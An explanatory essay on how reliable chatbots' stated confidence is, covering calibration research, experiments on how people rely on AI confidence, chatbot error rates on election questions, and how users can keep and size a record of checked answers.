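Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on topics ranging from simple facts to matters such as voter ID and asylum support. Its staff marked the answers on accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were reliable and that no chatbot repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented outdated information as current, or gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. The chatbots were also clearly inconsistent in a few cases.

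A record can go out of date even if the model never changes. If the government changes who qualifies for asylum support, an answer that was right last month becomes wrong, and a model without information about the change can keep giving it with the same confidence. Asking the same question on many days will catch such failures, but doesn't show much about how the model answers other questions. Ten weeks of daily answers to 22 questions produce about 1,500 answers per chatbot but cover only 22 topics.

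*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency on questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. It tested 18 models on 544 questions, in groups of four closely related ones. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when all four tries in a group had to succeed.

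Chance would produce most of that fall. A model that is right 97% of the time, with its mistakes scattered at random, will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time. If it had instead failed every question in a few groups and none in the rest, the stricter score would have stayed close to 97%. The five best models also got at least one question right in every group, so their mistakes were mostly occasional slips on tasks they could do. Someone who needs a single answer can still use 97%, but someone who needs four such answers to all be right should use the lower figure.

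The result is also a reason not to judge a model by one seed question. For the least consistent model, the share of groups with at least one right answer was 80 percentage points higher than the share with four right answers, so one right answer was weak evidence of how the model would answer the next, very similar question. But some mistakes followed a pattern that a record could capture. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, so a user who sends pictures should record those questions separately.

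### Updates, tools and hidden instructions

Further training can improve a model's answers without much changing its stated confidence. Before training in mathematics, Qwen3-8B stated an average confidence of 98% on Ni and colleagues' mathematics problems and got 47% right. Afterwards it stated 97% and got 60% right. On factual questions, it stated 93% before and 91% after, and got 31% right both times. A track record from before the training would have underestimated the model's later accuracy on mathematics by about 13 points but still been roughly right on facts. A user who kept one record for both subjects would have seen only the average of the two.

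The training also improved how well stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones in mathematics, raising AUROC from 0.63 to 0.72. Correcting the old map only for the new accuracy would therefore have missed part of the improvement. Other updates could worsen the separation, so a user can't know in advance whether adjusting for a new base rate will be enough.

A new tool can make a model more accurate while making its high confidence less reliable. Suppose the developer adds web search to the model from the 100-answer record. The 80 answers at "95%" stay the same, with 68 right. The model now looks up the other 20, gets 14 right instead of 8, and states 95% for all 20. Its overall accuracy rises from 76% to 82%, but the accuracy of its "95%" answers falls from 85% to 82% because they now include the weaker answers. The user also loses the "60%" that marked the answers most in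 need of checking.

Developers can change a model's stated confidence without retraining it. Most chatbots work under a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the company places before the user's messages and that users usually can't see. If the company adds an instruction to sound decisive, the model might state 90% for the same answers it used to give at 60%. The user would notice because the record has no entry for "90%", but might not notice a change to "95%" if the record already has an entry for that level.

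Counting how often the model states each confidence level can reveal such changes, as it can with a new subject. A steady count is less reassuring, because an update could change which confident answers are right without changing how many the model gives.

Signals from inside a model seem to remain reliable after updates better than stated confidence does. Ni and colleagues trained companions on data from one stage of Qwen's mathematics training and tested them at other stages, where their ECE stayed between 0.092 and 0.119. The companions transferred less consistently to later versions trained with a different method, which taught the model to reason about its own confidence. Ni and colleagues think this method changed the model's internal activity too much for the companions to read it well.

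## Do people use AI confidence well when they see it?

Even a track record that still applies helps only users who apply it correctly. In the earlier example of an overconfident model, users who lapsed into taking its confidence at face value more than half the time would have done better not to look at it. Experiments give some idea of how people respond to AI confidence, but none of those described here gave participants the model's track record at each confidence level.

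### Noticing that the numbers are wrong

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Each participant answered first, then saw an AI's answer with a percentage for its confidence, and then gave a final answer. The "AI" was a script that was right 70% of the time, while people working alone were right about 65% of the time. The script's average confidence was 60% for one group of 42 people, 70% for a second group and 80% for a third. After ten practice photos without feedback, participants said whether the AI's confidence was too low, about right or too high. They then judged 30 more photos.

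Only 11 of the 42 people with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and 12 of the 42 with the underconfident one recognised that it was underconfident. Most of the others thought the confidence was about right. Ten photos are too few to reveal much, so these misjudgements aren't a sign of carelessness. Even someone who knew every answer would have seen the overconfident AI get seven out of ten right, and a calibrated AI with 80% confidence would get seven or fewer right about a third of the time.

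People still relied more on the AI when its stated confidence was higher. They adopted its advice 40% of the time when its average confidence was 60%, and 70% of the time when its average confidence was 80%, although its answers were equally accurate. They followed wrong advice more often from the overconfident AI than from the calibrated one (41% against 28%), and they rejected right advice more often from the underconfident AI. The calibrated AI raised their accuracy by 11.9 percentage points between the first and final answers, compared with 7.2 points for the overconfident AI and 6.5 for the underconfident one.

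All three versions therefore helped. Every group that saw the AI's answers also saw a confidence figure, so the experiment can't show whether people with the overconfident AI would have done better without that figure.

### What happened when people were told

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with another 126 people. This time they told participants during the practice phase whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also gave feedback after every practice photo and reported the AI's overall accuracy at the end of the phase. About three quarters of the people with a miscalibrated AI now described its confidence correctly, but their final answers hardly improved.

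| AI's average confidence (accuracy 70%) | Advice adopted, not told | Advice adopted, told | Accuracy gain, not told | Accuracy gain, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 45% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% | 57% | 59% | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% | 70% | 46% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

When the AI was overconfident, the warning made people rely on it too little. Adoption of its advice fell from 70% to 46%, well below the 59% among people with a calibrated AI that was right just as often. The warned group followed less wrong advice but also rejected more right advice, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. In the questionnaire, people who had learned that the percentages were inflated also trusted the AI's predictions less than the unwarned group did (an average rating of 4.4 against 5.2). Li and colleagues suggest that people apply social rules to computers and read overconfidence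 as arrogance.

The wording of the warning may explain part of the overreaction. Its example was an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, when the real gap was 10. The word "overconfident" also implies that users should lower the stated confidence, but not by how much. With a track record, participants would have known to read 80% as 70%. They weren't given that figure for each confidence level, though they could have worked out the average gap from the accuracy feedback.

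The evidence that disclosure fails is also weaker than it looks. Li and colleagues ran the two experiments one after the other, so they didn't randomly assign people to hear the warning or not. With 42 people in each group, the 0.8-point improvement for the overconfident AI has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so the warning could have recovered most of the 4.7 points lost to overconfidence, or none of them.

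Many of the people who noticed the overconfidence seem to have then made the opposite mistake, which the earlier calculation leaves out. In that calculation, correcting the confidence gained 20 points and failing to correct it lost 20. If noticing overconfidence were enough to correct it, looking at the confidence would lose about 10 points on average over the 100 answers with 26% of people noticing, and gain about 10 with 74% noticing.

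### Labels that point the wrong way

A general warning doesn't identify which answers carry misleading confidence. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a 2026 AAAI conference paper, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues studied misleading confidence answer by answer. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each. People in a pilot study had solved about 26% of such puzzles alone. The AI, again a script, was right on ten puzzles and labelled its confidence in each answer high, medium or low. On eight puzzles it stated high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. On seven it did the reverse, and on the other five it stated medium confidence.

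Seeing the advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points when the confidence label was high for correct advice or low for wrong advice, and by 2 points when the label was the reverse. Fregosi and colleagues call these calibrated and miscalibrated confidence. By that definition, though, even a perfectly calibrated model becomes miscalibrated whenever one of its 90% answers is wrong. The comparison is closer to one between good and bad resolution, and it shows how strongly people follow a confidence label, whether or not it is misleading.

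Low confidence in correct advice did more harm than high confidence in wrong advice. The researchers calculated a ratio that is above 1 when people respond to advice in the harmful way more often than in the helpful way. Among people who started with the right answer and then saw wrong advice, the ratio was 0.14 when the AI had low confidence and 0.46 when it had high confidence. High confidence misled more people, but most still kept their right answer. Among people who started with a wrong answer and then saw the right one, the ratio was 6.29 when the AI had low confidence and 0.54 when it had high confidence. The AI's low confidence led most people to reject the correct answer.

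People already seem to heed an AI's doubt, and may treat an answer as wrong because the AI is unsure of it, even when it is better than their own guess. This complicates the rule of heeding doubt and disregarding certainty.

The confidence labels matched whether the advice was correct on eight of 15 puzzles, hardly better than a coin toss, so anyone who had checked their record could reasonably have ignored them. The researchers didn't tell participants how reliable the labels were. Fregosi and colleagues think participants sensed which labels were accurate anyway, because they rated advice as slightly more useful when its label was accurate (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). But the difference between high-confidence advice, which averaged 2.48, and low-confidence advice, which averaged 1.87, was about five times as large.

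The size of the effect is uncertain because the two kinds of label came with different puzzles, and everyone solved them in the same order. If the puzzles with misleading labels were harder to learn from, that would explain some of the 18-point difference.

### What people infer without a number

People form an impression of how sure a model is even when its stated confidence is hidden. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured that impression in 301 people, using GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 answers with the models' ordinary explanations but no confidence figure, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

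Participants' estimates barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60. The models' own token probabilities, which participants couldn't see, reached 0.75 to 0.78. The models' explanations therefore left out a fairly useful signal of which answers were right.

People also overestimated how often the models were right, but that finding depends partly on the questions. The researchers chose them to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Participants used to chatbots doing better on everyday questions would have looked overconfident even if their expectations were sensible. The choice of questions is less likely to explain the low AUROC, since the models' own probabilities had a much higher AUROC on the same questions.

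In the second experiment, the researchers varied the certainty and length of the explanations that 179 other people read. Each explanation began with a version of "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and was long, short or a single sentence with only the answer and the degree of certainty. The single sentences had a median of nine words, and the long explanations had 64 to 115 depending on the model. People believed answers more when the wording was more certain, which suggests that they understood it. They also believed longer explanations more, but the extra words didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentences.

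The researchers had spread the three wordings evenly over the questions, so "I am sure" did not indicate that the model had assigned its answer a high probability. To simulate wording that did reflect the model's confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses in which the wording happened to match the model's token probability. In that subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones than the estimates of people who had read the ordinary explanations. Nobody in the study used a model whose wording consistently matched its probabilities. Chatbots didn't add such wording automatically when UC Irvine (2025) summarised the research.

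Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not make people's own answers more accurate. In the multiple-choice part, participants had to pick their own answer after reading the model's. They agreed with it 82% of the time and ended up about as accurate as the model, or slightly less. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing which answers to doubt didn't help because they had no better answers to give. A user who can look things up is in a stronger position, since confidence can guide what to check, but this part of the experiment didn't test that.

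### What "likely" means

When a model states its confidence in words, readers may take those words to mean a different probability than the model would. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, compared the probabilities that models and 123 survey respondents assigned to 17 phrases. GPT-4's median differed from the respondents' by 15 percentage points for "likely" and 10 for "probable", but matched it for "almost certain" and "about even".

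In *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, Kejriwal (2026) gives the example of a model that uses "likely" for an 80% chance when a reader takes it to mean about 65%. The headline Fortune published applies this to chatbots in general. In *When "Probably" Isn't Enough*, an article from Kejriwal's institute, Ballon attributes roughly those figures to GPT-4, now an old model.

Newer models interpret probability words more like people do. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 11 expressions and compared the results with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did but gave most of them somewhat higher probabilities. Their averages for "likely" and "unlikely" were both higher than people's, by a total of about 11 points, which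 is less than GPT-4's 15-point difference on "likely" alone. That comparison is approximate because the two studies used different surveys of people. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at about 37%. People disagree about that word, with some placing it near zero and others near 50%.

Petridis and colleagues also asked each model to turn a number into a phrase and then, in a separate request, to turn the phrase back into a number. Most models returned a number reasonably close to the original, but a few did no better than chance. Users who asked one of those few for words instead of a percentage would lose most of the information in the percentage.

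None of this measures how often "likely" answers are right. If a model means 80% by "likely" and its "likely" answers are right 80% of the time, a reader who takes it to mean 65% is 15 points too low, which adds 0.0225 to their Brier score. If the model is overconfident and those answers are right only 65% of the time, the same reader's estimate is correct even though they misunderstood the word. A user who tracks how often "likely" answers are right doesn't need to know what the word is meant to convey. For everyone else, a number is safer than a word. Ballon reports Kejriwal's suggestion that systems could show a numerical range beside the word.

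### When any answer is enough

The most dramatic figures on reliance come from experiments that varied whether people could see an AI's answers, but not its stated confidence. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five such experiments, with 3,132 people in total. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always say that they didn't know. Some could also see answers from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash.

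In one experiment, with 310 people, 44% of responses were "I don't know" without the AI and 3% were with it. In three of the others, among people who weren't paid for accuracy, 27.5% of answers were right without the AI and 9.2% were with it. One of those three also measured people's confidence. Among those not paid for accuracy, it averaged 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it.

The researchers wanted the AI's advice to be wrong, so they picked details that people seldom describe online, expecting the model to make up its answers. It almost always did. The fall in accuracy therefore doesn't show how chatbots affect accuracy on ordinary questions. Stronger models, including GPT-5.5, failed on the hardest of the six questions but often got the others right.

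Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people's willingness to answer can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was so bad. But participants couldn't know in advance how bad it was. Someone who has found chatbots right about most films would have good reason to expect the same here. Participants had no record for this kind of question and no warning from the model. A better model might have warned them, since the stronger models tended to state 25% confidence on ConfidenceBench's unknowable questions. The film experiments didn't test whether such a warning would have brought back the "I don't know" responses.

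Financial incentives restored a few of the "I don't know" responses. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know", so answering was worthwhile only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. When participants saw these terms again before every question, "I don't know" responses among people with the AI rose from 2% to 8%, and right answers rose from 11% to 16%. People also consulted the AI less, about 4.5 times in six questions instead of 5.3. The results were similar in the last experiment, where the AI's advice appeared automatically.

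Even so, access to the AI cost the paid participants money. In the first experiment with payment, where answering "I don't know" cost nothing, those who could consult the AI lost about 6 cents per question on average, while those who couldn't lost about 1 cent.

### Hiding, correcting or training

None of these studies compared the same AI with and without its stated confidence, and the case for hiding confidence depends on that comparison. The closest evidence weakens that case. Readers of the ordinary explanations in Steyvers and colleagues' first experiment saw no number, yet they still overestimated the models and could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. The film questions suggest that an answer can persuade people by itself. Hiding the number would remove one cue that may mislead people, but it would leave others, such as length and tone, that nobody can check against a track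 record.

Correcting the AI's stated confidence before users see it has better support than warning them about overconfidence. In Li and colleagues' first experiment, people with the calibrated AI improved their accuracy by 4.7 points more than those with the overconfident one. Warning people about overconfidence recovered an estimated 0.8 of those points. If software displays 70% when the model stated 80%, users don't have to work out how far to adjust, which is the step they seem to get wrong.

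A corrected display also works when a model's stated confidence carries no information. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on ConfidenceBench, it would show roughly 55%, the model's overall accuracy, beside every answer. Users would then ignore the stated confidence without having to try, and they would know how accurate the model was, which they wouldn't if the confidence were simply hidden.

Correcting a model's stated confidence using its track record works only if somebody has a record for the right subject and model version, since a correction based on another subject can be worse than none. Without such a record, hiding an inflated confidence figure may well be safer than showing it with a warning, but that is a guess.

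Some evidence also suggests that the most accurate number isn't always the most helpful to show. Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which making an AI look more confident than it was sometimes improved people's decisions, because people don't take probabilities quite as stated. Fregosi and colleagues warn that overstating confidence this way could do harm where mistakes are serious. Li and colleagues worry that anyone allowed to adjust confidence to help users could also do so to manipulate them. An honest number has the practical advantage that users can check it against results.

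Training has had the least thorough test. Li and colleagues' participants practised on only ten photos. Most learned that the AI was miscalibrated, but they didn't learn to separate doubts about its confidence from doubts about its answers. Feedback can also do lasting damage to trust. In a betting game described in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2023), a few mistakes with badly wrong confidence lowered people's trust and performance, and recovery was very slow. Users who see a model's worst errors early might keep rejecting good answers long after a fair record would justify accepting them. Giving people replacement figures in training, such as "treat 80% as 70%", might avoid this.

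Participants in these studies were never told to ignore an AI's confidence, so the results can't show whether people are able to. Li and colleagues' experiments, shown in the table, come closest to testing this. Before the warning, people took advice 70% of the time from the AI that averaged 80% confidence and 40% of the time from the one that averaged 60%. After the warning, the rates were 46% and 45%, which is appropriate because the two AIs were right equally often. This is a hopeful sign that people can disregard a model's general level of confidence once they know that level is wrong. But both groups then took advice much less often than people using the calibrated AI (59%), and the comparison doesn't show whether they still trusted an AI's answers more at 90% confidence than at 70%.

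A proper test would show several groups the same answers, with the confidence hidden, displayed, corrected, or displayed with an instruction to ignore it. If people in the last group still believed the high-confidence answers more, the instruction would have failed. Users who doubt they could follow such an instruction would find it easier not to ask the chatbot for a number.

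## What records a user would need

A user who asks a model how confident it is, as a number, needs past results to interpret the answer. Tests such as ConfidenceBench can suggest which models are worth asking, but few people ask chatbots the questions in those tests. The user also needs a record of the confidence the model stated on questions like their own and whether each answer was right.

### What to write down

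Each entry in a log should include:

- the date, subject and language of the question
- the exact model and version, and whether the user reached it through an app, a website or a developer interface
- the tools the model had, such as web search, and any setting for how long it reasons
- the wording of the request for confidence
- the stated confidence, copied down before checking the answer
- whether the user checked the answer, and why they picked that one
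- whether the answer was right, and how the user decided

The table shows part of an imaginary log. The user asked for confidence the same way each time: "Give the probability, from 0 to 100, that your answer is correct."

| Date | Question | Model and tools | Stated | Why checked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Oct | Tax: deadline for a late return | Model A 3.1, app, web search | 95% | Random pick | Wrong (tax office website) |
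| 12 Oct | Tax: home office allowance | Model A 3.1, app, web search | 95% | – | Not checked |
| 14 Oct | Arithmetic: √867 and √456 | Model A 3.1, app, no tools | 95% | Looked odd | Right (calculator) |
| 19 Oct | Elections: latest poll for governor | Model A 3.1, app, web search | 80% | Random pick | Right (poll-tracking site); changed to wrong on 21 Oct |
| 26 Oct | Tax: penalty for late payment | Model A 3.2, app, web search | 60% | Random pick | Right (accountant) |

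A user would need to record the model's reasoning setting as well as its name. When ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort, its Brier scores were 0.117 at the standard level, 0.121 at the high level and 0.141 at the low level. The score at the low level varied a good deal between runs, so the real difference may be smaller, but a user who switches settings can't assume that the old record still applies.

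Records also need dates, because a product can change while keeping its name. States United's *AI and Elections* describes a study of voter questions during which Google's AI search began returning lists of links instead of summaries. The change began around 2 February 2026 and affected election questions more than others. A log labelled only "Google AI" would have mixed results from two different products.

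Recording the model's stated confidence before checking its answer guards against hindsight bias. A user who has just learned that an answer was wrong may remember the model sounding less sure than it did.

### Deciding what counts as right

The log records the source of each check so that the user can correct an entry if the source turns out to be wrong. On 20 October 2026 the American firm Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had been making up its survey data, which chatbots had been quoting for months. Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) counts 869 answers that quoted the firm's figures, which the nonprofit had collected since late July while monitoring seven AI products. Most of the answers cited websites that track polls. A user who checked one of them against the same kind of website would have found the same false figure and marked the answer right.

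Even then, whether the answer was wrong depends on what the user wanted to know. It matched what the firm had published, but it was no use for predicting how people would vote.

Published error rates are hard to compare because definitions of an error vary so much, as four tests of chatbots before the 2026 US midterm elections show. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that nearly 36% of election answers in a test by the startup Forum AI contained at least one factual error. *We asked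 AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) reports that six chatbots failed to name the congressional district 48% of the time when the Washington Post asked them for voter guides to particular addresses.

All four figures could be correct, since each test asked different questions and counted different failures. Gardner also gives a stricter figure for the same answers about how to vote, 5.9%, which counts only those that could have misled a voter into, say, missing a deadline. Someone who only wants to cast a valid vote might use that figure, while someone who plans to print the answer in a leaflet should use 13.9%. Users should decide what counts as a failure before checking any answers, or they may be tempted to forgive the mistakes of a model they like.

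A long answer with ten independent claims, each 97% likely to be right, contains at least one mistake about a quarter of the time. A user who asks for a confidence figure for each claim should record whether each claim was right.

Automatic marking saves work but adds its own errors. Forum AI graded the chatbots with its own AI model, which it built with help from industry experts. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked to review the underlying data in response. Scale AI also uses a language model to mark Humanity's Last Exam, and warns that a different judge model could give slightly different results in borderline cases.

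Errors in marking answers right or wrong make stated confidence look less informative than it is. Suppose a judge mismarks 10% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. A group of answers that is 85% right will then appear 78% right, and a group that is 40% right will appear 42% right. The difference between the groups shrinks from 45 points to 36, and because resolution depends on the square of that difference, measured resolution falls by more than a third. Marking a random sample by hand would show how often the judge errs.

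### How many answers to check

The standard formula for a 95% margin of error gives the number of checks a user needs to estimate an accuracy *a*:

checks needed = 3.84 × *a*(1 − *a*) ÷ margin²

If a model is right 85% of the time, a user needs about 49 checks to estimate its accuracy with a margin of error of 10 percentage points, and about 196 for a margin of 5 points. Halving the margin quadruples the number of checks. The user needs that many for each combination of subject and confidence level, so four subjects with five levels each require about 980 checks for the 10-point margin and about 3,900 for the 5-point margin.

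The 100-answer record used throughout is therefore more reliable for answers at "95%" than for answers at "60%". With 80 answers at "95%", the user can estimate their accuracy to within about 8 points. With only 20 answers at "60%", the margin is about 21 points around the observed 40%, so the true figure could easily be 25% or 55%. To reduce that margin to 10 points, the user would have to check about 92 answers at "60%". Since the model gives only a fifth of its answers at that level, the user would need to ask about 460 questions.

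The precision a user needs depends on the decision. For example, a model might be right 85% of the time when it states 95% confidence. A user who needs a 67% chance of being right before acting can then tolerate a margin of error of 18 points, which takes only about 15 checks. A user who needs an 80% chance would have to make nearly 200 checks.

Very low error rates take more checks to establish. To be 95% sure that a model is wrong less than 1% of the time when it states a given confidence, a user needs about 300 checks without an error. If there is one error, the user needs about 470. Even a model that is wrong once in 200 answers on average has a 22% chance of getting through 300 checks without an error, so most users testing such a model would need more than 300.

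Small public tests have the same limits. *epistemic-bench*, a personal project, measures calibration with 30 multiple-choice questions. For a model with 85% accuracy, the margin of error is about 13 points. If the answers are split equally among three confidence levels, the margin at each level is about 22 points. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by ISD, a group that researches extremism and online manipulation, collected 400 answers from each model across ten states. At 85% accuracy, the margin is 3.5 points for all the answers together, but 11 points for any one state if the answers are spread evenly.

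Asking the same questions again doesn't shrink the margin of error. Claude Opus 4.5 got 74.5% of the 200 questions right in all three runs by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, so its accuracy on those questions was very stable. But they are only a sample of the questions someone might ask, and the margin for similar questions is still about 6 points.

### When a record starts to pay

Weighting a model's stated confidence by its track record can work better than ignoring it, even if the user lacks precise estimates at every confidence level. The difference the record shows between good and bad answers only has to be larger than the record's own errors.

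Suppose a user has checked *N* answers, and the model gave a share *w* of them at a confidence level whose true accuracy is *o*. The accuracy the user observes at that level will differ from *o* by chance, with an average squared error of *o*(1 − *o*)/(*wN*). This error affects only the share *w* of future answers given at that level, so *w* cancels out and the level adds *o*(1 − *o*)/*N* to the user's Brier score. If there are *K* levels, and their accuracies aren't too far from the overall accuracy *a*, the total is about *K* × *a*(1 − *a*)/*N*.

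A user who ignores confidence has only one number to estimate, which adds *a*(1 − *a*)/*N*, but gives up the resolution. The two methods break even when

**checked answers = (*K* − 1) × *a*(1 − *a*) ÷ resolution**

In the 100-answer example, *a*(1 − *a*) is 0.182 and the resolution is 0.032, so weighting starts to do better than ignoring the stated confidence after about 6 answers. If the accuracies at the two levels differed by 11 points instead of 45, the resolution would be only 0.002 and the user would need about 90 answers. If the model used ten levels instead of two with no gain in resolution, the break-even point would rise from 6 answers to about 50, so someone with a short record should group the confidence levels into two or three bands.

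The approximation is poor for very short records because it assumes that each confidence level has received its usual share of the answers. A user's first six answers would include none at "60%" about a quarter of the time, and a single answer at that level would give an estimated accuracy of either 0% or 100%. Even if the user falls back on the overall accuracy when a level is empty, weighting the model's confidence and ignoring it both score about 0.21 after six answers. Both are worse than the 0.182 that someone who knew the model's accuracy exactly would score by ignoring its confidence.

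A user who takes "95%" and "60%" at face value scores 0.166, and a fixed record needs nearly 30 answers to beat that score. The running tally described earlier needed more than 100 because its average included badly informed early guesses.

Chance also makes a short record look more useful than it is. Even if confidence carries no information, answers at some confidence levels will be more accurate than others by luck, which raises the calculated resolution by about (*K* − 1) × *a*(1 − *a*)/*N*. A sensible rule is to start weighting when the calculated resolution is at least twice that amount. In the 100-answer record, the calculated resolution is 0.032, well above the threshold of 0.004. With 20 answers spread over ten levels, the threshold would be 0.164, close to the highest resolution possible at 76% accuracy.

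### Borrowing from other subjects

A user who starts asking about a new subject can combine the model's general record with a few new checks. Suppose the model's "95%" answers have been right 85% of the time in general, and the user decides to count this as 20 checks, with 17 right. If 6 of the first 10 such answers checked in the new subject are right, the combined record is 23 out of 30, so the user should treat the next one as about 77% likely to be right. The ten new checks alone would have suggested 60%, with a margin of error of about 30 points either way.

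The weight of 20 isn't arbitrary. It should reflect how much the model's accuracy varies between subjects. If *s* is the standard deviation of that accuracy, then under the usual statistical model for this problem, which treats each subject's accuracy as a draw from a beta distribution,

weight of the general record = *a*(1 − *a*)/*s*² − 1

At 85% accuracy, a weight of 20 suits a model whose accuracy typically varies by about 8 points from one subject to the next. If it varies by 15 points, the general record counts as only about 5 checks, and the estimate after six right answers out of ten is 68%. If it varies by 3 points, the general record counts as about 140 checks, and the estimate after the same result is 83%. A user with records in several subjects can roughly estimate *s* from them, though part of the variation they see will be chance.

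The same calculation works after a model update, with the old version's results as the general record.

Borrowing from the general record slows a user down when a new subject is very different from the old ones. On the popular misconceptions described earlier, the model's answers at "95%" were right only 35% of the time. After 20 checks with 7 right answers, a user who gave the general record a weight of 20 would still estimate the model's accuracy at 60%. Users who have reason to expect trouble, for example because a subject is full of widely repeated myths, should give the general record much less weight from the start.

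### Why some checks should be random

Most people check the answers that look wrong, which helps catch mistakes but gives a poor estimate of how common they are.

Of the 80 answers at "95%" in the example, 12 were wrong. Suppose the user checks only the 20 that seem most suspicious, and 8 of them are wrong. The user's log would then have 12 right answers out of 20, an accuracy of 60%, when the true figure is 85%. A user who needs an 80% chance of being right would stop acting on these answers, although they are accurate enough.

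A random sample of 20 answers would contain 3 mistakes on average, which gives the correct figure of 85%, with a margin of error of about 16 points. To sample at random, a user could roll a die after each answer given with "95%" confidence and check the answer only on a six, while checking every answer given with "60%" confidence. Checking one confidence level more often than another doesn't distort the results, because the record tracks each level separately.

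A user can also keep checking suspicious answers and correct for the bias this introduces. In the example, the user has checked 20 suspicious answers and found 12 right, which leaves 60 others. If the user checks 15 of those at random and finds 14 right, then about 56 of the 60 are probably right, for a total of 68 out of 80, or 85%. This works only if the log includes the unchecked answers and the reason for each check, because otherwise nobody can tell how many answers the 15 represent.

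Other habits bias the record the other way, making the model look more accurate than it is. People tend to check what is easy to look up, and models are probably more accurate on such questions than on obscure ones. Seed questions that users write themselves have a similar weakness, since they cover what the user already knows. Leaving out answers that a search couldn't settle has the same effect if the model is most likely to get those wrong. A user should mark unsettled answers "unresolved" and see how much the estimate would change if they were all wrong.

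### Who can keep the record

Someone who checks five answers a day would need more than six months to make 980 checks and over two years to make 3,900. The developer would probably have replaced the model by then. But 200 checks would take only about six weeks, and they are enough to cover two subjects, with two levels of confidence each, to within about 10 points. One person could realistically do that, especially with help from a general record.

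A workplace can check many more answers than a single user. Twenty employees who each check two answers a day would reach 980 in five weeks and 3,900 in about 20. They probably ask similar questions, and some of them already review answers as part of their job. The company can have everyone ask for the model's confidence in the same words. It can often use a fixed version of the model through the developer interface, so the record doesn't go out of date without warning. The main difficulty is that the questions may be closely related, for example if forty of them depend on one regulation.

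Developers have access to by far the most conversations. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations with its chatbot Claude from a single week. About 0.51% of US conversations concerned elections or voting. At that rate, 250,000 conversations would include nearly 1,300 on the subject, enough to estimate an accuracy of 85% to within 2 points. But the analysis didn't check whether Claude answered correctly. Users seldom report whether an answer was right, and most never ask how confident the model is, so a developer that wanted a track record would have to ask the model for its confidence and check its answers. The developer also has an obvious interest in the result.

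Independent testers don't have that conflict of interest, and their records can be large. In the test that Gardner describes, which Innovating for the Public Good commissioned, a firm called Dewey Digital had collected 151,872 answers by late October 2026. The firm took its questions word for word from Google's most common search suggestions. The 13.9% figure for answers about voting comes from a sample of the October answers.

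The results differed by chatbot and by language. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three voting questions, Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. A user who relied on the overall figure would expect 86% of Claude's answers to be right when only about 67% were, and this mistake would add nearly 0.04 to the user's Brier score. In Spanish, 32% of voting questions got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

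The interface a tester uses can also affect the results. The Los Angeles Times' *AI doesn't have all the answers* (2024) describes a 2024 election test in which researchers reached the models through developer interfaces. The researchers acknowledged that these don't always give the same answers as the chatbots' websites. Someone who uses a chatbot's app should find out which interface a tester used before relying on the results.

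A tester who uses both interfaces should publish the number of answers and errors for each, because readers need those counts to judge whether a difference in error rates is real. With 100 answers from each interface, two error rates of around a third could differ by 13 percentage points by chance.

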